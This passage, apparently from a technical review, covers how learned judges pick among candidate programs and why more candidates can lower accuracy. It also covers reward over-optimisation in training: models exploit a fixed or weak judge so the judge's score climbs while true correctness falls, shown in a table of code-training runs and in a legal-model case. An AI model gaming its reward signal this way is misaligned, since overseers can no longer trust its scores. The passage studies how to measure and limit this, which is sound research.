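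Generating more candidates is an inefficient way to make up the difference, because the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of candidates, $N$. A score with $\rho=0.5$ needs a little under 3,000 candidates to match the best of 16 chosen perfectly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Doubling this bound means raising $N$ to the fourth power, which would give $16^4=65{,}536$ candidates here, but the formula is accurate only for very large $N$.

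Real scores don't follow the bell-curve model closely. On one set of artificial programming tasks, Reddy M and Karmakar measured a correlation of about 0.5, but choosing by score achieved only 32% of the quality of perfect selection at $N=4096$. On real code, a language model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, yet choosing by those scores achieved about 74% of the quality of perfect selection at $N=32$. Selection depends on whether the score picks out the best few candidates, which the overall correlation can be a poor guide to.

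The language models in this test judged programs without running them. The weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5, achieved 83.5% of the quality of perfect selection with two candidates and 72.9% with 32. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 85.5% and 82.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. A stronger judge therefore helped, at least up to 32 candidates on fairly easy problems.

### When more candidates make the result worse

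In the bell-curve model, extra candidates always help a little, but in practice they can make the result worse, as they did when the trained checker chose among more than about 512 programs. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how this happens when answers are either right or wrong.

Right answers get scores with an average of $\mu_c$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. With few candidates, the averages mostly decide which answer wins. With many, the extremes decide, because the highest of $n$ scores is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at about

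$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose a judge scores right answers 1.5 higher than wrong ones on average, and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the turning point comes at about 90 candidates. If it is 1.25, the turning point comes at about 66 million, which few people would ever reach. Two judges with the same average gap can therefore behave very differently.

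Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 problem-model pairs, each with 10,000 answers, using several learned judges. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy rose and then fell as candidates were added. They also devised a rule for when to stop. It fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the higher one belongs to the right answers, and estimates when accuracy will start to fall. With the judge most prone to this problem, the rule improved accuracy where extra candidates had been lowering it, and brought no gain where accuracy was still rising. The rule's assumption fails if the judge makes the same mistake as the generator and scores the wrong answers higher.

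With an exact check, there is no point past which more attempts make the result worse. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, 100 attempts will include a right answer 99.4% of the time, and the check will identify it.

Better training data for the judge helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study judges that learn from $M$ comparisons, each recording which of two outputs is better. They prove that, in an idealised model, the gain in true quality is at most

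$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $p$ is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a request, and $K$ measures how far selection moves away from the generator's ordinary outputs. When selection picks the best of $N$ outputs, $K$ is about $\ln N-1$ for large $N$. The limit therefore stops rising once $N$ passes about five times $pM$, and after that only more comparisons can raise it.

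Aouad and colleagues trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried up to 8,192 candidates. The best gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest judge, a curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The experiments used a larger model as a stand-in for true quality, so the results may differ for human preferences.

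### Training against a learned judge

Training applies stronger pressure than choosing among candidates, because it changes the generator to produce more of whatever the judge rewards. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true quality rises and then falls as the generator moves further from where it started, which Aouad and colleagues recount as the standard result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this reward over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps improving after true quality has stopped improving.

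Reddy M and Karmakar used four methods, each for 400 steps, to train a small language model to write programs. In the first, the judge never changed. In the second and third, they updated the judge every 25 steps with new verdicts on 10% of the recent programs. In the last, they ran the programs and rewarded the model based on the results. The table shows the judge's score and the true score, both averaged over the last 25 steps, and the highest true score during training.

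| Source of the reward | Judge's score at the end | True score at the end | Highest true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge that never changed | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| A judge updated with a language model's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| A judge updated with the results of running programs | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| The results of running every program | None used | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The model trained against the fixed judge ended with the highest judge score and the lowest true score. Running a tenth of the programs prevented most of the damage, and real results worked better than a language model's opinion of them.

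The table reports one run of each method, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a deliberately simple judge. Even the model trained on real results finished well below its highest score, so the judge doesn't explain the whole decline. Reddy M and Karmakar had also hoped to use the judge's errors on the programs they ran to detect when its scores were drifting from the true ones, but the size of those errors was almost unrelated to the gap between the judge's score and the true one.

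An October 2026 experiment on a legal reasoning model had a similar outcome. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that the reward rose during training, while accuracy on 320 questions not used in training fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on four.

Earlier studies cited in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that combining several judges reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining the judge on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before.

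An exact checker avoids this decline for the property it checks, because an output that breaks the specification never earns a reward. But training can still change which passing outputs the generator tends to return. If people estimated before training that one passing rota in a million was harmful, they would have to measure that rate again afterwards.
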